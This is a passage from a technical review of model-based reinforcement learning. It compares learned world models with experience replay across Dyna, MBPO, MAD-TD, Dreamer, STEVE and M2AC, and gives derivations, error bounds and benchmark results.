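Their remedy is to gather data in rounds. In each round, half of the new transitions come from running the current policy and half from a separate exploration distribution, such as an expert's behaviour. The agent adds them to all earlier data, refits the model and plans again. This removes the term $c_{\hat\pi}$ from the guarantee. If the model is optimistic about some region, the policy goes there, and its visits become training data. The policy may avoid regions about which the model is pessimistic, so the exploration data must cover the places where good policies go.

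The guarantee covers the best policy from all the rounds, or a random mixture of those policies, but it holds only if some model of the chosen kind fits the combined data well. If none does, more data will not help, and the designer needs a better kind of model.

Ross and Bagnell tried this iterative method on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls, using simple linear models. One task was to hover in noise, and one version of it added a delay that the models could not represent. The iterative method eventually worked with all three exploration distributions they tested, while fitting the model to a single batch worked with only one in each version. The iterative method also ended up better than the expert controller. An earlier algorithm that used the expert's data only in the first round improved and then stalled, which Ross and Bagnell attributed to a lack of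 exploration.

Fresh data did not prevent the policy from exploiting model errors once neural networks replaced the linear models. In *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) studied an agent that alternated between collecting real data, typically 3,000 steps at a time, and improving its policy entirely inside the model. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, the predicted score rose in each round while the real score fell. The agent collected data about its mistakes in the next round, but by then its policy was worse, and further planning could exploit new errors.

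One solution was to train several models on the same data and pick one at random for each simulated step, so that the policy could not rely on the mistakes of any single model. Planning continued as long as the policy improved in at least 70% of the models. With this method, the agent matched model-free agents on six simulated robots with about a hundredth of the real data. Stopping each round of planning according to real performance worked less well than this ensemble rule. It was too cautious and left little room for exploration, so the model ended up poorly trained. Some planning errors are useful because they lead the agent to real experience that shows where the model is wrong.

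### Data from old policies

Most Dyna agents with neural networks train their model on all the experience they have collected. After 100 equal-sized rounds of data collection, 1% of that data comes from the current policy, yet every simulated rollout uses the current policy.

Wang, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2023), in *Live in the Moment*, studied the model in MBPO, the online Dyna agent. They compared its error on data from all past policies with its error on 1,000 new transitions from the current policy, and the error on the new transitions was clearly higher. To check whether the model needed more training, they saved the buffer at several points and trained the model to convergence on each saved buffer. The error on new data hardly fell. They argue that this is partly because a network of limited size uses capacity to fit situations the agent no longer encounters.

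Their method, PDML, draws more training data from past policies that act like the current one, and always gives the current policy the largest weight. They also tried the simpler approach of favouring recent data, with four rates of decay. The table shows the scores on three simulated robots.

| Task | MBPO | Weighting by age, best of four rates | PDML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,126 | 3,383 | 3,641 |
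| Walker2d | 4,366 | 4,643 | 5,304 |
| Humanoid | 4,148 | 5,198 | 5,885 |

The improvement over MBPO ranges from 16% to 42% and takes little extra computation (72.0 hours of training on Humanoid against 70.8). The gain comes from how the model uses the real data, since the data are the same kind in each case. However, Wang and colleagues warn that a model fitted closely to the current policy may generalise less well and do poorly on tasks that require exploration. This fits the asymmetry above, because concentrating the model on the current route makes finding a shortcut even less likely.

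### A ten-hero game

*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) reports the most detailed recent test of the whole loop. The test uses a battle arena game in which two teams of five heroes fight over 22 towers, with 206 units on the map. A team wins by destroying the other's base, and a game lasts at most 6,000 time steps. One policy controls all five heroes on a side. The opponent is the policy that the developers distribute with the game.

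Four processes run at the same time and never wait for each other:

- One trains the model continuously and takes a quarter of every batch from the policy's 100 most recent real games. It releases a new version about every seven minutes.
- Another trains the policy inside the latest model, with rollouts of 1,400 steps.
- A third plays the newest policy against the real opponent and sends the recorded games to the model's training process.
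- The fourth plays 60 real games per side with each new policy to measure its performance.

Unlike Dyna-Q, this agent never updates its policy directly from real transitions. Real games affect the policy only through the model and the choice of which policy to keep.

Before the loop began, a policy trained in an earlier model won 33.7% of real games on one side, called radiant. The first run of the loop raised this to 53.0%, but training was unstable. Two runs, whose learning rates differed by a factor of six, came to win about half of their 60 test games, but four to six updates later they won at most eight. This drop happened repeatedly, even though the model was training on the policy's latest games throughout.

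None of the measurements Kieto took inside the model tracked the collapse. The correlation with real wins was 0.23 for simulated reward, 0.16 for simulated deaths and −0.10 for simulated towers destroyed, compared with 0.84 for real kills and 0.82 for real deaths. Real kills and deaths fell because the policy was learning to stop fighting. The model gave too much experience, the game's reward for progress, to heroes who stayed safe, and the training reward also penalised deaths, so avoiding fights looked like a good strategy in simulation.

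Removing the death penalty delayed the collapse by about ten updates. Adding an anchor to the training loss prevented it. The anchor term penalises the policy for moving away from the best policy so far in real games. A new policy replaced the anchor only if it won at least nine more radiant games out of 300. With both changes, the loop ran for 69 updates without a reset, and the final policy won 421 of 600 radiant games (70.2%) on game seeds that Kieto had reserved for reporting.

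Retraining repaired much of the model. The original model had learned from 2,000 games between other players, and on games like those it predicted the right number of tower falls. Kieto then tested it on 100 games played by the final policy, which no model had trained on. The first three rows show errors after 200 simulated steps, and the last column shows the error of predicting that nothing changes.

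| Measure | Original model | Retrained model | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero position error | 22.8 | 9.7 | 28.5 |
| Hero health error | 127.5 | 69.4 | 104.9 |
| Tower health error | 87.0 | 42.7 | 48.8 |
| Predicted tower falls per real one | 1.79 | 1.16 | – |

To measure the effect of this repair, Kieto froze each model and trained the same starting policy in it for 40 updates, with two random seeds per model. The policies from the original model won 49.0% of 600 real games and those from the retrained model won 58.2%, a difference of 9.2 points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 14.7). The full loop won 70.2%, another 12 points higher, but the experiment cannot separate the effects of the anchor, the continuing updates to the model, and the extra training and hardware.

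The result has other limits. The policy won only on the radiant side, which also wins every game when the opponent plays itself. The opponent wins those games in less than half the time the policy takes. Each run of the loop used one seed, and hand-written rules supplied parts of the model, such as when new units appear. The project also used about 46,000 real games, most of them to select policies, so it does not show that the method saves real data.

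Some errors survived all this retraining. In the retrained model, heroes died only 42% as often as in the real game, and stuns occurred only 17% as often. The policy's heroes took too many risks, dying 3.3 times per kill, and a stun came before 7% of their kills, compared with 26% of the opponent's. The policy lost about 30 heroes per game, so the retraining data included many deaths, yet the model still underpredicted them. Collecting real experience where a model is wrong therefore does not always correct it. Kieto infers that the policy learned to play the parts of the game that the model represents well, but has not tested this by improving the simulated fights. The policy already played in much the same style before the loop began.

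## What does a learned model add to replaying stored experience?

In the three-square corridor, the Dyna agent's model was only a table of remembered transitions, so the agent could have done just as well with experience replay. Replay takes less computation than a learned model and never produces an impossible state, so a learned model needs some other advantage to justify its errors.

### Why replay is hard to beat

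Van Hasselt and colleagues turned this into a general argument. Suppose a model reproduces every transition the agent has observed, and the agent queries it only at state–action pairs it has already met. Every simulated transition then duplicates a stored one, so planning makes the same updates as replay and performs equally well. An imperfect model used this way introduces errors into those updates, so, other things being equal, it should not outperform replay.

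One experiment compared replay and Dyna in a small maze, using agents with identical value networks. The Dyna agent also had networks to predict the next view, the reward and the end of the episode. Both agents needed fewer real steps as the number of updates per step rose. The improvement was similar for both, so the benefit of planning in this maze came from making more updates.

Learned models and replay need different amounts of compute and memory. An Atari model may have to predict a whole screen image to supply one transition, while replay only reads from memory. But a replay buffer grows with every stored transition unless the agent discards old ones, while the model's network stays the same size.

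### The linear case

Sutton and colleagues noted that planning with a fitted linear model gives the same result as applying *least-squares temporal-difference learning* (LSTD) directly to the data. This holds even if the model is poor. LSTD calculates the weights at which the average temporal-difference update is zero, and replay moves toward the same weights one update at a time.

Take states A and B again, with features 1 and 2. The agent has seen A lead to B with no reward, and B end the episode with a reward of 1. With a discount of 0.9, LSTD gives

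$$w = \frac{1 \times 0 + 2 \times 1}{1\,(1 - 0.9 \times 2) + 2\,(2 - 0)} = \frac{2}{3.2} = 0.625$$

The alternative is to fit a linear model first. The best fit again predicts the next feature as 0.4 times the current one, and here it also predicts the reward as 0.4 times the current feature. Solving that model gives $w = 0.4 / (1 - 0.9 \times 0.4)$, which is also 0.625. The model is inaccurate, since it predicts a feature of 0.4 after A when the true one is 2. The values are wrong too (0.625 and 1.25 instead of 0.9 and 1), but planning and replay give the same wrong values.

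Parr, Li and colleagues (2008), in *An Analysis of Linear Models, Linear Value-Function Approximation, and Feature Selection*, proved this in general. Let $\Phi$ be a matrix with one row of features per state, $P$ the transition probabilities under a fixed policy, and $R$ the expected rewards. The least-squares model of the next features is $M = (\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top P\Phi$, and the least-squares model of the reward is $b = (\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top R$. Solving the model and substituting these two expressions gives

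$$w = (I - \gamma M)^{-1} b = (\Phi^\top\Phi - \gamma\,\Phi^\top P\Phi)^{-1}\,\Phi^\top R$$

The right-hand side is the LSTD solution. The result also covers action values for a fixed policy.

Even here, the model helps to locate errors. Parr and colleagues show that the remaining Bellman error equals the model's reward error plus the error in its predicted features multiplied by the discount factor and the weights. At state A, the reward error is −0.4 and the feature error contributes $0.9 \times 1.6 \times 0.625 = 0.9$, for a total of 0.5. A designer would therefore look first for features that predict the next state better.

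Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that these equivalences do not carry over easily to nonlinear value functions or to agents that are also improving their policy. Any advantage a model has over replay would have to come from these cases.

### Rainbow against SimPLe

The best-known test of the critique used 26 Atari games. SimPLe, which Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues introduced in 2019, updates its policy only with data from a learned model. With 102,400 real interactions per game, about two hours of play, it did well against Rainbow DQN, a replay agent that adds six improvements to DQN. But Rainbow's settings were meant for 50 million interactions.

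Van Hasselt and colleagues adapted Rainbow to 100,000 interactions. The main changes were to update after every real step instead of every fourth, to start learning after 1,600 steps instead of 20,000, and to build targets from 20 steps of reward instead of 3. They also used a smaller network. This agent learned from 3.2 million replayed transitions, compared with SimPLe's 15.2 million simulated ones.

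They scaled each game's score so that random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, then took the median over the games. Rainbow matched SimPLe after 70,000 interactions and finished about 25% higher. They report that Rainbow won 17 of the 26 games, but by the scores they list for each game, it won 16.

Rainbow's lead depends on using the median. The mean of the same scaled scores is about 0.36 for SimPLe and 0.29 for Rainbow, because SimPLe was far ahead on several games. In Pong, SimPLe scored 5.2 and Rainbow scored −19.3, close to the −20.7 of random play. Rainbow also won some games by a wide margin, such as Hero, where it scored 6,857 against SimPLe's 1,295. The result undermines the claim that data-efficient learning needs a model, but it doesn't show that replay is better in every case.

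Much of Rainbow's improvement came from updating more often. When it went back to updating every fourth step, its performance fell sharply. Replaying four times as many transitions per update, which kept the total the same, did not make up the loss. The experiment also compares two complete agents with different learning algorithms, so it can't isolate the effect of the data source.

### One step or many

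Holland and colleagues came closer to isolating that effect by adding a model to DQN and leaving the rest of the agent alone. Their Dyna agent trained on 100,000 real frames and 100 simulated transitions per real frame. They compared it with three agents that had no model:

- DQN with the same 100,000 real frames.
- DQN with the same real frames and as many updates as the Dyna agent.
- DQN with 10 million real frames, as many as the Dyna agent's real and simulated frames together.

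Each result is an average over 30 runs. The comparison with the second agent matters most because it shows whether the simulated data add anything beyond the extra updates. With one-step rollouts, the simulated data added little in any of the six games except Seaquest. The model was an exact copy of the game, so better model learning could not have helped. Another agent, with linear values and a different learning rule, gave similar results.

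The agent did much better when it made the same 100 predictions per real frame in fewer, longer rollouts. It clearly beat DQN with extra updates and came close to the performance of the DQN agent that had seen a hundred times as many real frames. Holland and colleagues conclude that a model has to produce unfamiliar experience to be worth using.

Learned models kept some of this advantage. Planning with a network trained beforehand on 500,000 transitions from DQN agents beat extra updates in five of the six games, usually with rollouts of medium length. In Asterix, ten rollouts of ten steps worked best. The exception was Space Invaders, where the model predicted bullets poorly. Bullets are essential for scoring, but they are so small on the screen that errors in predicting them hardly affect the training loss.

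That test did not count the 500,000 transitions as part of the agent's experience. When the agent had to learn its model as it played, planning consistently beat extra updates in only three games. Holland and colleagues call the gain modest, though to their knowledge it was the first time that planning with a learned model had reduced the real data needed on Atari.

### More updates without a model

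If most of the benefit of planning comes from extra updates, an agent could simply raise its replay ratio instead. That alone often makes learning with neural networks unstable, and much of the work on replay agents since 2020 has tried to prevent this. REDQ, which Xinyue Chen and colleagues introduced in 2020, made 20 updates per real step and used an ensemble of critics to keep the value estimates under control. In 2023 Pierluca D'Oro and colleagues reached higher ratios by periodically resetting the networks and retraining them from the buffer. BRO, from 2024, combined resets with a larger, regularised critic.

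Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024) note in *MAD-TD* that ensembles take more computation, that resets require the agent to keep all its old data, and that a robot may behave dangerously just after its policy is reset. They also argue that both methods treat the symptoms of a problem that replay alone can't solve.

Suppose the warehouse robot's buffer shows it driving from square 4 to square 5 and then turning left. Its actor has since changed and would now turn right in square 5. The target for square 4 therefore contains the critic's estimate for turning right in square 5, which the robot has never tried. If that estimate is too high, the target is too high as well, and replaying the stored transition more often moves the value of square 4 closer to it.

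For linear action values, Voelcker and colleagues separate out the part of the update that causes the trouble. Let $D_i$ hold the frequencies with which past policy $i$ visited each state–action pair, and let $P$ hold the transition probabilities. Let $\Pi_i$ and $\Pi$ be the action choices of past policy $i$ and of the current policy. Learning is stable if the matrix on the left is positive definite, which roughly means that each update pulls the weights back towards the solution:

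$$\sum_i D_i\,(I - \gamma P\,\Pi) = \sum_i D_i\,(I - \gamma P\,\Pi_i) + \gamma \sum_i D_i\,P\,(\Pi_i - \Pi)$$

The first term on the right is always positive definite, which is much the same reason that replay is safe for evaluating the behaviour recorded in the buffer. The second term is zero if the current policy acts like the old ones, but otherwise it comes with no such guarantee. The case for stability therefore weakens as the policy moves further from its data.

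They then measured the effect on a simulated dog that learns to walk. During training they held back 5% of the transitions, and later returned the simulator to those states and took the actions the current policy preferred. The critic's error was larger on the held-back transitions than on the training data, and larger still on the preferred actions. The critic also overestimated values, more so with 16 updates per real step than with 8 or 1.

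### A little simulated data

A model can supply the missing transition by simulating a right turn in square 5. MAD-TD uses a learned model to generate 5% of each training batch, or about 26 of 512 transitions, and replays the rest from its buffer. For each generated transition, it takes a state from the buffer and the action the current policy would choose there, and the model predicts the reward and next state. The agent updates its actor and critic eight times per real step but its model only once.

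Adding model data removed the early overestimation and closed the gap between the critic's error on held-out transitions and its error on the policy's preferred actions. As the number of updates rose, scores on the dog tasks improved or held steady with model data but stalled or fell without it. The model mostly helped by keeping training stable under frequent updates. Once the critic was stable, extra updates brought little further gain except on the hardest task, making the dog run.

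Voelcker and colleagues also had the model simulate random actions instead of the policy's own, and performance fell almost to the level without model data. Performance also got worse when most of the data came from the model, apparently because the agent had begun to exploit model errors. SynthER, a method that generates extra data resembling the buffer, failed on most of the hard tasks. These results fit the critique by van Hasselt and colleagues, since more data like the buffer's did not help. The useful data were about actions that the policy now preferred and the buffer lacked.

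It is harder to reconcile with Holland and colleagues' finding that one-step rollouts gained little, since those rollouts also used the current policy's actions. The number of possible actions may explain the difference. An Atari agent has at most 18, and its replay buffer may well contain most of the relevant ones for familiar states. The dog has dozens of continuous joint controls, so it has almost never tried the exact action the policy prefers. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

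MAD-TD ended up performing about as well as BRO on the hardest tasks, learned faster early on, and barely benefited from resets, while BRO did poorly without them. BRO was better on some simple tasks, and MAD-TD learned more slowly on tasks with rare rewards. MAD-TD's simulated transitions start only from states in the buffer, so it corrects for untried actions but not for states the old policies never reached.

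### Learning from imagined rollouts

Dreamer relies on its model much more heavily. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe its third version, DreamerV3; a later account appeared in *Nature* as *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*. Dreamer learns as follows:

1. An encoder compresses each image or set of sensor readings into a short code, and a recurrent network keeps a summary of what has happened so far. Together they form the model's state.
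2. From this state and an action, the model predicts the next code, the reward and whether the episode continues. Training also requires it to reconstruct the original input from the state.
3. Starting from states in the replay buffer, the actor chooses actions inside the model for a rollout of 16 steps. Dreamer never has to generate an image during these rollouts.
4. The actor learns only from the simulated rollouts. The critic learns from them and, with a weight of 0.3, from real sequences in the buffer.

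In the real environment, the agent samples actions from its actor without searching ahead, so this is background planning. The rollouts contain the current policy's own actions and run for many steps, neither of which replay can provide. Replay still supplies the rollouts' starting points and all of the model's training data.

DreamerV3 performed well on more than 150 tasks using the same settings for all of them. On the Atari test with 26 games and 400,000 frames per game, it outscored SimPLe and also SPR, a replay-based agent without planning. In Minecraft, it was the first agent to collect diamonds without human data or a planned series of easier tasks. Every agent that Hafner and colleagues trained on Minecraft found a diamond within 100 million steps.

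Raising the replay ratio also steadily improved DreamerV3's results on the tasks where Hafner and colleagues tried it, so frequent updates can work without resets. These comparisons between whole agents don't show how much of the success comes from the simulated rollouts, but an ablation suggests that a good part comes from elsewhere. Performance dropped far more when the researchers stopped the reconstruction loss from shaping the model's state than when they stopped the reward and value losses from doing so. So a learned model can help by giving the actor and critic a better description of the state, whether or not the agent plans with it.

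The same goes for MAD-TD, whose version without simulated data still learned its state description by training a model. MR.Q, which Scott Fujimoto and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a model only to learn its state description. It trains that description by predicting rewards and next states, and learns its values from replay without simulated rollouts. It was competitive with DreamerV3 on several benchmarks.

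Dreamer 4 (2025) cannot act in the environment during training, so it practices in its learned model instead. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, reports that it was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft purely from offline data.

### Using the model to choose actions

Van Hasselt and colleagues criticize one use of a model, forward planning that updates values. They expected models to be more useful for backward planning and for searching ahead from the current state. Replay can't do this kind of search because the current state usually isn't in the buffer, and if it is, the buffer contains only what followed the actions the agent took there.

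They tested the search in a four-room grid. The agent learned its values by ordinary Q-learning from real transitions, and used a learned table of transitions only to look a fixed number of steps ahead before each move. Deeper search reduced the number of steps the agent needed to complete 100 episodes. With this method, a shortcut that exists only in the model sends the agent on a detour, but the agent never uses it to update the stored values.

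Alver and Precup compared replayed and simulated experience in small grid mazes, some with lava to avoid, using neural networks and 50 runs per agent. They trained one version of a background planner on only real transitions from a replay buffer, one on both real and simulated transitions, and one on only simulated transitions. More simulated data generally slowed learning, and the planner trained only on simulated data sometimes never reached the best policy, especially in the mazes that were harder to model. The rollouts were only one step long, so compounding error was not the cause. The planner trained only on real transitions is in effect a replay agent, and van Hasselt and colleagues had predicted its advantage.

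The decision-time planners in the same study, which did not train their value estimates on simulated data, did slightly worse when they searched further ahead with an imperfect model, but shortening the search fixed the problem. Their advantage was clearest when the task changed. A background planner kept learning from transitions that its model generated from the old task until the model had learned the new one. When the agents had to perform in unfamiliar mazes without further training, the decision-time planner could still use its model to improve on its learned policy, while the background planner could rely only on the values it had already learned.

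These were small mazes, but there is a similar hint on Atari. EfficientZero, which searches a tree of predicted outcomes before each move, had the best scores on the 26-game test used to evaluate DreamerV3. It also used prioritised replay and reset its games early to collect more varied data, so Hafner and colleagues caution that a direct comparison is difficult.

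## How do later agents limit the harm of an inaccurate model?

A designer who cannot make a model accurate everywhere can still control how much the agent relies on it. The agent can keep its rollouts short, mix real transitions into each batch, or discard predictions that are likely to be wrong. The best-known agent of this kind is MBPO (model-based policy optimization), which Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *When to Trust Your Model*.

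### The MBPO loop

MBPO trains its policy with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a replay method for continuous actions. SAC adds a bonus for varied actions to the ordinary reward, which keeps the agent exploring.

The model is an *ensemble* of neural networks, like the one Kurutach and colleagues used. Each network outputs a Gaussian distribution over the next state and reward, with a mean and a variance for every number it predicts. The variance lets a network represent randomness in the environment. Each network trains on its own random resample of the real data, so the networks tend to agree where data are plentiful and differ where data are scarce.

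The settings below come from a faster reimplementation that Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) built for *Stealing That Free Lunch*.

1. Every 250 real steps, the agent retrains seven networks on its real transitions and keeps the best five for making predictions.
2. At each real step, it acts with its current policy and stores the transition in a buffer of real experience.
3. It draws 400 states at random from that buffer. In each one, the current policy chooses an action, and one of the five networks, picked at random, supplies the reward and next state. The simulated transitions go into a second buffer. In versions with longer rollouts, the agent continues from the predicted state and picks a network again at each step.
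4. It updates the actor and critic 20 times. Each update uses a batch of 256 transitions, of which 95% (about 243) are simulated.

MBPO's 20 updates per real step use 5,120 transitions, but only 256 of those are real. SAC alone uses the same number of real transitions when it makes one update per step with a batch of 256. MBPO therefore makes 20 times as many updates without reusing its real data more often.

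Janner and colleagues call the simulated sequences *branched rollouts* because each one branches off from a state the agent really visited. Some earlier agents began every rollout at the start of the task, so to learn about step 900 they had to simulate the 899 steps before it, and by then the prediction might be useless. A branched rollout can begin at step 900. The original Dyna agents also started from visited states, but their rollouts were one step long.

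### How long should a rollout be?

Janner and colleagues derived a bound on how far a policy's real return can fall below the return that branched rollouts predict. It depends on the rollout length $k$ and two kinds of error. The first, $\epsilon_\pi$, is the difference between the current policy and the one that collected the data, measured as the largest share of action probability that has moved in any state. The second, $\epsilon_m$, is the average share of probability that the model misplaces on the data-collecting policy's states. After some algebra, the bound on the shortfall is

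$$2R_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^k \epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{2\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma} + \frac{k\,(\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi)}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

The first term is the error from starting in states that an older policy reached. It shrinks as the rollout gets longer, because the current policy has chosen more of the actions. The last term is the error from the model itself, which grows with every simulated step.

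Extending the rollout by one step lowers the first term by $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi/(1-\gamma)$ and raises the last by $(\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi)/(1-\gamma)$. Since $\gamma^k$ is at most 1, the increase is always at least twice the decrease. The bound is therefore lowest at $k = 0$, even if the model makes no errors on the old policy's data. Setting $k = 0$ means not using the model at all.

The pessimism comes from the $2\epsilon_\pi$ in the last term. It assumes that the model generalises as badly as possible when the policy changes. Janner and colleagues checked this by training a model on one policy's data and then continuing to improve the policy without retraining the model. They measured the model's error on each new policy along the way. The error did rise as the policy changed, but the rise was slower when the model had more training data. They used the measured slope to estimate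 $\epsilon_{m'}$, the model's error under the *current* policy, and derived a second bound from it:

$$2R_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^k \epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{k\,\epsilon_{m'}}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

Now adding a step to a $k$-step rollout lowers the bound as long as $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi$ is larger than $\epsilon_{m'}$, where $\epsilon_\pi$ is the policy change and $\epsilon_{m'}$ is the model's error. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the best length is 69 steps if $\epsilon_{m'}$ is half of $\epsilon_\pi$, and 11 steps if it is nine tenths. If $\epsilon_{m'}$ is as large as $\epsilon_\pi$, the best length is still 0.

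The formula justifies some use of a model, but it guarantees very little. If $\epsilon_\pi$ is 0.01 and $\epsilon_{m'}$ is 0.005, choosing the best rollout length lowers the bound from $200\,R_{\max}$ to $169\,R_{\max}$, which is still more than the maximum possible return of $100\,R_{\max}$. Janner and colleagues set a schedule of rollout lengths for each task instead of calculating them from the formula.

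Pan, He and colleagues (2020), in *Trust the Model When It Is Confident*, object that theoretical bounds of this kind show how to train a model but not when to use it. The estimated error is large early in training, when an agent has little data and needs the model most. They also object to the penalty for moving away from an old policy, since an agent with an almost perfect model should be free to search among all policies. *Meta-Model-Based Meta-Policy Optimization* (2020) finds a gap in the derivation for branched rollouts. The derivation treats each state as the product of a single earlier rollout, although several overlapping rollouts should count.

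### Results on simulated robots

Janner and colleagues tested MBPO on simulated robots from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of tasks, with full episodes of 1,000 steps. MBPO learned about ten times faster than model-free agents on some tasks and finished with similar scores. On Ant, a four-legged robot, it needed 300,000 real steps to match SAC's score after 3 million. It needed the equivalent of 14 minutes of movement on the one-legged Hopper and 40 minutes on the two-legged Walker2d. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil later confirmed the advantage over SAC on six Gym tasks using only one-step rollouts, but the same agent often learned nothing on similar tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite.

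Janner and colleagues also changed parts of the agent to see what mattered, using Hopper:

- **The model.** SAC with as many updates as MBPO but no simulated data learned only slightly faster than ordinary SAC. Extra replay therefore could not explain MBPO's speed on this task. But this version of SAC had none of the stabilising methods of later replay agents such as REDQ.
- **The rollout length.** The best schedule lengthened rollouts from 1 step to 15 between real steps 20,000 and 100,000. Keeping the length at 1 preserved much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, even though the model was still fairly accurate at that range, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning.
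- **Model exploitation.** The policy's returns in the model and in the real task were closely correlated, so the policy was not profiting from the model's mistakes. On the other tasks, the model tended to underestimate real returns.

These results support short rollouts as a simple safeguard. But a fixed schedule gives every starting state the same rollout length at a given time, while a learned model is usually accurate in some states and inaccurate in others. An agent that could estimate its model's error in each state could use long rollouts where the error is low and avoid the model elsewhere.

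### STEVE: weighting each target by its uncertainty

A year before MBPO, Buckman, Hafner and colleagues proposed a method that adjusts the rollout length for each transition (*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Ensemble Value Expansion*, 2018). Their agent, STEVE, trains its critic on real transitions and uses the model only to compute the targets.

Each stored transition has several possible targets. The ordinary one adds the real reward to the critic's estimate for the real next state. A second target comes from simulating one step beyond that state, and adds together the real reward, the predicted reward and the critic's estimate for the simulated state. Longer targets use more simulated steps, up to a limit. *Model-based value expansion* (MVE), the method that STEVE extends, always uses the longest target.

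STEVE instead takes a weighted average of all of them. It trains four critics, four transition models and four reward models, which give 64 versions of each target. It weights the mean of each target's versions by one over their variance. Suppose the targets with zero, one and two simulated steps have means of 10, 13 and 20 and variances of 1, 2 and 10. Their weights are about 62%, 31% and 6%, and the combined target is 11.6. The longest target has little influence because its versions vary the most.

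Buckman and colleagues first tested STEVE on a chain of 100 states, with a table of values and a fixed policy. With a perfect model, both STEVE and MVE needed a fifth as much data as ordinary learning. When the model sent the agent to a random state 10% of the time, MVE diverged, but STEVE still converged twice as fast as ordinary learning.

They then compared STEVE with MVE and with DDPG, the model-free method that both build on, on simulated robots. On the four hardest tasks, only STEVE showed significant learning within 5 million frames. Versions that used ensembles but weighted the targets equally or by a fixed rule learned quickly at first, then fell behind DDPG. This is evidence that STEVE's weighting helps, though they ran each of these versions only twice.

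On most tasks, STEVE gave about half the weight to targets with at least one simulated step. On Humanoid, where 376 numbers describe the state, that share fell almost to zero early in training, so part of STEVE's gain there may come from averaging several critics rather than from the model. Buckman and colleagues later found signs that STEVE also reduces overestimated values, which would fit this explanation.

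STEVE's main weakness is in how it weights targets. A target's expected squared error is its variance plus the square of its *bias*, the amount by which it is wrong on average. Buckman and colleagues could not find a reliable way to estimate the bias, so they left it out of the weights. If all 64 versions of a target have the same wrong value, STEVE gives that target a very large weight.

### Three reasons a prediction can be wrong

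Whether networks will agree on a wrong answer depends on why the answer is wrong. *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* (Abbas, Sokota and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three causes of error.

*Randomness in the environment* (or aleatoric uncertainty) limits even a perfect model. On the slippery warehouse floor, "north" fails one time in ten, and no amount of data makes it possible to predict which time. *Lack of data* (parameter uncertainty, a form of epistemic uncertainty) means that many different networks fit the observations equally well. If the robot has never visited the far corner, each network will predict something different there. *Model inadequacy* means that no network of the chosen kind can represent the environment. If the robot's path curves and the model can only represent straight lines, the best line is still wrong after a million examples.

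Disagreement among an ensemble's networks mainly indicates a lack of data. With enough data, the networks converge on similar predictions, even if those predictions are wrong.

A network's own variance carries different information. The networks in MBPO learn a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ by minimising a loss that, for a single predicted number $y$, is

$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2$$

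A network that cannot reduce its error in some region can still lower this loss by raising $\sigma^2$ there. The best value of $\sigma^2$ is the average squared error, whether the error comes from randomness or from a network that is too small. For example, a straight line fitted to $x + \sin x$ leaves errors that the network can model as noise, although the function is deterministic.

| Cause of the error | Does more data remove it? | Does a larger network remove it? | Do the networks disagree? | Is a network's own variance high? |
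|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness | No | No | Only while data are scarce | Yes |
| Lack of data | Yes | No | Yes | Not reliably |
| Model inadequacy | No | Yes | Less and less as training continues | Yes, where there are data |

Abbas and colleagues checked the last row by training networks on 5,000 points from the curve $x + \sin 4x + \sin 13x$. A large network fitted the curve, and its ensemble disagreed only outside the range of the data, as it should. Smaller networks could not fit the curve. The variance they predicted was high where they were wrong, but ensemble disagreement did not reliably show those errors. Dropout and randomised prior functions, two other common ways of estimating uncertainty from lack of data, failed in the same way.

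### Planning with a model that is too small

Abbas and colleagues then tested the idea on Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings a two-link arm upwards. They added MVE to DQN and varied the size of the model. With 128 or 64 hidden units, the model could learn the dynamics, and planning could speed up learning. With 16 or 4 units, it could not learn them, and planning did severe damage.

Their remedy, selective MVE, also averages targets of different lengths, but it relies on the model's learned variance. Let $\sigma^2_{1:h}$ be the sum of the variances over the first $h$ simulated steps. The weight of the $h$-step target is proportional to

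$$\exp\left(-\sigma^2_{1:h}/\tau\right)$$

where $\tau$ sets how sharply uncertainty reduces the weight. In the experiments $\tau$ was 0.1. If the summed variances after one, two and three steps are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.45, the weights are about 72%, 27% and 1%.

With this rule, even agents using the 4-unit and 16-unit models learned faster than DQN and reached the same final performance, averaged over 30 runs. Agents using the larger models benefited too, probably because some of the models' early predictions were good while others were not.

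Two further tests support this explanation. Training the model with the new loss but using all its predictions equally did not prevent the failure, so the gain came from using predictions selectively. Replacing the learned variance with ensemble disagreement worked about as well early in training, but performance later collapsed, probably because the 4-unit networks had converged on similar wrong predictions. In an ensemble of 20 such networks, disagreement tracked the true error less well as training went on, while learned variance tracked it better. A combination of the two tracked the error best throughout.

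Acrobot is a small task, and the experiment uses a 4-unit network only to create this problem. The result still matters for harder tasks, where even a large network may be too small.

### M2AC: filtering and penalising

M2AC, the agent that Pan and colleagues propose, keeps most of MBPO's design, including the ensemble, the branched rollouts and SAC, but checks each simulated transition before using it:

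1. The agent simulates one step from a batch of states, picking a network at random for each.
2. It scores each transition by how far that network's prediction lies from the predictions of the others.
3. It ranks the transitions and keeps a fixed fraction with the lowest scores.
4. It subtracts a small multiple of the score from the predicted reward of each transition it keeps. The actor then has less to gain from places where the model is doubtful.

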